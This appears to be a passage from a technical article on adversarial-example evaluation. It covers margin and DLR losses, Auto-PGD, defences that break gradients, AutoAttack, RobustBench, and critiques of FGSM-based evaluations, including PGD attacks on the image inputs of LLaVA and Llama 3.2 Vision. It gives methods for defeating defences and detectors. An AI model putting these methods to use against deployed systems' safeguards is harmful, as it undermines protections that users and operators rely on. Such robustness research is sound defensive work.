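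On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, this loss found 0.6 to 4.5 per cent more targeted examples, depending on the defence, than the best of three older losses, including CW. It matters less for robust accuracy, because MultiTargeted compares each target only with the correct class and so isn't affected when the highest-scoring class among the others changes.

### A step size that never changes

No fixed step size suits every model. For example, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examines a defence that trains several networks to disagree with one another. The defence's original evaluation used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, and reported 48 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01.

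Tripling the step size alone lowered accuracy to 26 per cent. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20 per cent and 250 steps to 10 per cent, after which more steps made no difference. Using three starts lowered it to 7 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. Repeating that attack several times lowered accuracy to zero.

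Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user doesn't have to choose a step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, which can carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss;
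- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step, Auto-PGD returns to the best image it has found. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The user sets only the number of steps.

This helps, for example, on the curve where PGD alternated forever between $d = 0$ and $d = 0.8$. Only every other step improves the loss, so the first condition holds and the step shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4. If we ignore momentum, the attack then returns to 0.8, its best point so far, and steps to 0.4, where the model is wrong.

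### When the scale of the logits matters

The scale of the logits affects sign-step PGD on the CW loss only in special cases, although researchers often criticise the loss for depending on it. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry, so the attack visits exactly the same images, at least until the classifier's first error.

The scale does matter when the gradient is too small for the computer to represent. This rarely happens to a margin gradient in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many people use to save memory, the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and an ordinary model's input gradient could fall below that.

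The scale of the logits also matters to methods that use the gradient's size. The original Carlini-Wagner attack uses a constant $c$ to weight the loss against distance, so rescaling the logits changes the right value of $c$. Adam mostly cancels the scale, but it adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to its denominator, which shortens the steps when gradients are about that small.

A factor that varies from image to image is a more serious problem. If a defence multiplies the logits by $a(x) > 0$, its decisions stay the same, but the gradient of the margin becomes

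$$\nabla_x\big(a(x)\,m(x)\big) = a(x)\,\nabla_x m(x) + m(x)\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

The second term can point in any direction. In an extreme case, the defence divides the logits by the size of their margin. Every correctly classified image then has a margin of exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and PGD-CW never moves the image.

Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. The attacker maximises

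$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For an image with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the first being correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by ten gives −20/40, which is the same. Any positive factor cancels, even one that depends on the image.

The ratio loss has its own weakness, because an attack can raise it without getting closer to an error. Lowering the third logit from 1 to −3 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.25, although the correct class still leads by 2. The loss also needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for their two-class ballot task.

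Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 defended models, running each attack for 100 steps with five restarts. They ran ordinary PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes. The table gives average accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the ordinary PGD variant that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget.

| Loss | Ordinary PGD | Auto-PGD |
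|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss lowers average robust accuracy by about 4.5 points, and replacing ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD lowers it by one or two. Using the DLR loss instead of CW lowers it by another point, but only with Auto-PGD. DLR's main advantage is that it fails less badly on individual models, where the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

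A few models strongly affect these averages. In Croce and Hein's main results, one apparently undefended network kept 89.48 per cent accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but 0 per cent under the targeted version of DLR. If its scores in the comparison were similar, it alone accounts for about two points of the 5.5-point gap between cross-entropy and DLR.

The targeted version of DLR combines the ratio with MultiTargeted's approach:

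$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

Croce and Hein ran the targeted attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points. On MNIST it usually did slightly worse, as MultiTargeted did.

### Defences that break the gradient

Changing the loss or the step size does not help if the defence gives the attacker no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Almost all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence under test. The new attacks were usually simpler than those earlier ones.

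Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. The standard remedy is to run the real defence when computing the prediction but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step changes the image only slightly, the approximation can leave the image as it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

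Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, makes the whole network discontinuous. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch many outputs on or off. The gradient is therefore correct only in a very small region around the image.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a reported 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent. It needs two million gradients per image, so few evaluators would run it routinely. The result also means the defence had made adversarial training much less effective.

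Attacks on random defences need to average the gradient over the defence's randomness at each step. Mixup inference, for example, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. The original evaluation computed several adversarial images separately and averaged those, which left an accuracy of about 57 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues included the random blending in the model they attacked, so that each step used a gradient averaged over many blends. Accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent of the same network without the defence.

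Defences that detect adversarial images can defeat PGD-CW whatever the value of kappa. One such detector adds noise to the image and checks how far the logits move. A small kappa leaves the image close to the class boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class. The detector also checks whether the top class has an abnormally large lead, which a large kappa can produce.

Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and made the attacked image match its logits:

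$$\min_{x'} \; \| z(x') - z(x_t) \|_2^2$$

The resulting image has a normal lead as well as a wrong label. The detector's inventors claimed that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks at 8/255. It caught 17 per cent of these images, or 10 per cent in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged its gradients over the noise, the detector caught none.

### A defence that depended on the attacker's loss

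In one of the 13 cases, changing the loss was enough to break the defence. The network does not compute logits in the usual way. It turns the image into a list of features $g(x)$ and compares them with a fixed point $\mu_i$ for each class. The predicted class is the one whose point is nearest:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_i \| g(x) - \mu_i \|_2$$

The inventors used the negative of each distance as a logit, then applied softmax and cross-entropy so that they could run a standard attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 24 per cent.

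Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the logits. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a large constant had worked against distillation, so they tried it here, and accuracy fell to 18 per cent. This drop suggested that the attack had a numerical problem, but rescaling had not solved it, since some accuracy remained.

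They then stopped using the softmax and attacked the rule that the network actually applies. For each wrong class $t$, they minimised the squared distance to that class's point:

$$L_t(x) = \| g(x) - \mu_t \|_2^2$$

Accuracy fell below 0.5 per cent on the same network and at the same budget of 0.031, under an attack that still followed gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues left as an exercise whether PGD on the CW loss would also have worked. Croce and Hein's results suggest that it would. They tested the same defence, which kept 89.48 per cent accuracy under cross-entropy but only 0.49 per cent under untargeted DLR, which is the margin divided by another logit difference. An evaluator who had run PGD-CW as well as cross-entropy would probably have found the problem without designing a special attack.

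A defence that combines many networks through an error-correcting code needed more changes to the attack. Its implementation applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in sequence, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and switching to the CW loss lowered accuracy under attack from a reported 57 per cent to below 20 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to below 5 per cent by targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and counting the attack as successful if the input was misclassified at any step.

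### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most evaluators cannot spend weeks designing an attack for every model, and a defence's inventors have little incentive to try. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test, AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The last column shows the largest gap between each attack and the best of the four on any model they tested.

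| Attack | What it does | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error, for each of nine classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps those that help; up to 5,000 tries, no gradients | 70 points |

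Every attack in the table except the one using the targeted DLR loss failed badly on at least one model. Combining the attacks is more reliable because they rarely fail on the same model.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended models. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than in an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

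AutoAttack also compares well with much longer searches. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.04 per cent, almost the same as Gowal and colleagues' combined attack did with 200,000 gradients per image.

On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56 per cent, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57 per cent. Square Attack uses no gradients, so its better result against two gradient-based attacks is a sign of gradient masking. Longer gradient searches reduced accuracy to 88.21 per cent, so the gradients are misleading in places but still useful.

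RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, corrects the figure when someone finds a stronger attack, and flags models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It classified 93.68 per cent of ordinary images correctly and 73.71 per cent under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th, and an ordinarily trained network had zero accuracy under attack.

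AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as the second-place entry shows. MeanSparse adds an operation to the first-place network, and AutoAttack alone gives the modified network a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent, which would rank it first on the list. Auto-PGD with a BPDA-style gradient for the added operation lowers this to 73.10 per cent, below the score of the network without MeanSparse.

Other entries had larger errors. The robust accuracy of a defence based on differential equations fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when someone also tested it on adversarial images computed on the network it was built from. The robust accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.

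For conventional adversarially trained networks, running more attacks after AutoAttack lowers the measured robust accuracy only slightly. Eleven entries have a best-known figure below AutoAttack's because their developers also ran MultiTargeted, and the largest difference is 0.13 points.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, while Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The leaderboard supports both positions. An evaluator can rely mainly on AutoAttack for a standard network trained with standard adversarial training. A model with a new layer, a random step, a detector or an unusual output rule needs an attack designed around that feature.

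### FGSM and CW rows in recent papers

Papers on image defences now often report PGD-CW alongside AutoAttack, as Mahdi and colleagues did in 2025. Evaluations in newer applications often rely on one or two older attacks, with little to check the results against.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses PGD to attack the image inputs of two open models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack used the model's own training loss, and each test used 500 questions. The paper describes FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack as background but doesn't run either.

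| Budget | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA, especially at large budgets, but a weak attack would explain the results at least as well. Llama's accuracy rises between 8/255 and 128/255, and true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points could explain much of the rise, however.

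At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still answers half the questions correctly. An attacker with that much freedom should be able to push accuracy lower, though not necessarily to zero, because a model can guess some answers from the question alone.

The steps were long enough to cross the whole pixel range at that budget, so short steps can't be the cause. Fox and colleagues ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, which may have rounded small gradients to zero. They also scored answers leniently, counting an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer or was part of one. A good first check would be to repeat the attack in 32-bit arithmetic with a loss on the logits of the correct answer.

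*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* relies on FGSM more heavily. In this 2026 benchmark, AI agents audit models that predict illness or death from patients' records. The agents combine four tests into a security score out of 100, and FGSM contributes up to 35 points. Several of the models are built from decision trees and have no gradient, so the agents compute FGSM on a simple substitute model and transfer the result.

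One tree-based model, trained on FGSM examples, gets full marks on this test and a total of 90.41, which the benchmark rates as ready for production. The paper acknowledges that the model may be robust or the substitute may never have given the attack a useful direction, and that the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The rating depends on the answer, because with no points for FGSM the total would be 55.41, and the benchmark does not recommend any model that scores below 65. Two of the three AI agents reproduced the reference scores in all 18 of their runs. This shows that agents can carry out the audit as written, but a weak test remains weak even when they implement it correctly.

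### Whether the cheap rows are worth keeping

The main objection to rows for FGSM and similar attacks is that they make an evaluation look more thorough than it is. The paper on networks trained to disagree listed many attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that three of them, including PGD, were close variants of one another, so if one failed the others were likely to fail too. Despite its many attacks, the paper overestimated robustness by 48 points.

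Attacks that need little compute are still useful. FGSM can reveal gradient masking, PGD-CW would probably have exposed the nearest-point defence, and including either attack in a per-image worst case can't make the result less accurate.

Even similar attacks can find different errors. Lin and colleagues ran five targeted attacks, four of them Auto-PGD with different losses, against one CIFAR-10 defence at 16/255. Per 10,000 attempts, the cross-entropy version found on average 21 adversarial examples that the other four attacks all missed, the CW version 9 and the DLR version 79. These gains are below one per cent but matter in some applications. Mahmood and colleagues note that an attack that succeeds 5 per cent of the time could change the result of a close election.

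On balance, the attacks that take little compute are worth running and reporting, but only as checks on the evaluation. Their results belong in a separate table or an appendix, where Tramèr and colleagues also suggest putting attacks that ignore the defence. The main claim should rest on AutoAttack or a similar combination of attacks, and on at least one attack designed for the defence.

### What to report

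A reader needs enough detail to repeat the evaluation and to notice a weak setting. The examples in the table describe a possible PGD-CW run.

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | L-infinity, 8/255, pixels from 0 to 1 | Readers may assume another norm or pixel scale |
| Loss | Margin on logits, untargeted | "CW" could mean the minimum-distance attack |
| Kappa | 50; largest lead reached was 12 | Transfer results and confident errors depend on it |
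| Steps | 200 | Readers cannot tell whether the search was long enough |
| Step size | 2/255, halved at steps 100 and 150 | The attack may be unable to cross the budget |
| Restarts | 10, each from a new random point | One unlucky start may hide an error |
| Scoring rule | Error at any step, after rounding to 8 bits; images already misclassified count as errors | Scoring only the last image can miss errors |
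| Worst case | Share of images that survived every attack | The lowest single row overstates robustness |

The scoring rule should also specify how rejected images count and, for a random defence, how many times each image was classified. Lin and colleagues' rule is a good example of how to handle rounding. At every step, they rounded a copy of the image to 8 bits, brought it back within the budget and counted a success only if the model misclassified that copy. The attack continued from the unrounded image.

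The result should include the number of test images, because with 1,000 images the sampling error is larger than many of the differences between attacks in this section.

The main result is the worst case over all attacks, which the evaluator has to compute image by image. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks left 20.44 per cent accuracy, but only 18.50 per cent of the images survived all four. Publishing the list of surviving images with the model lets other researchers attack those first.
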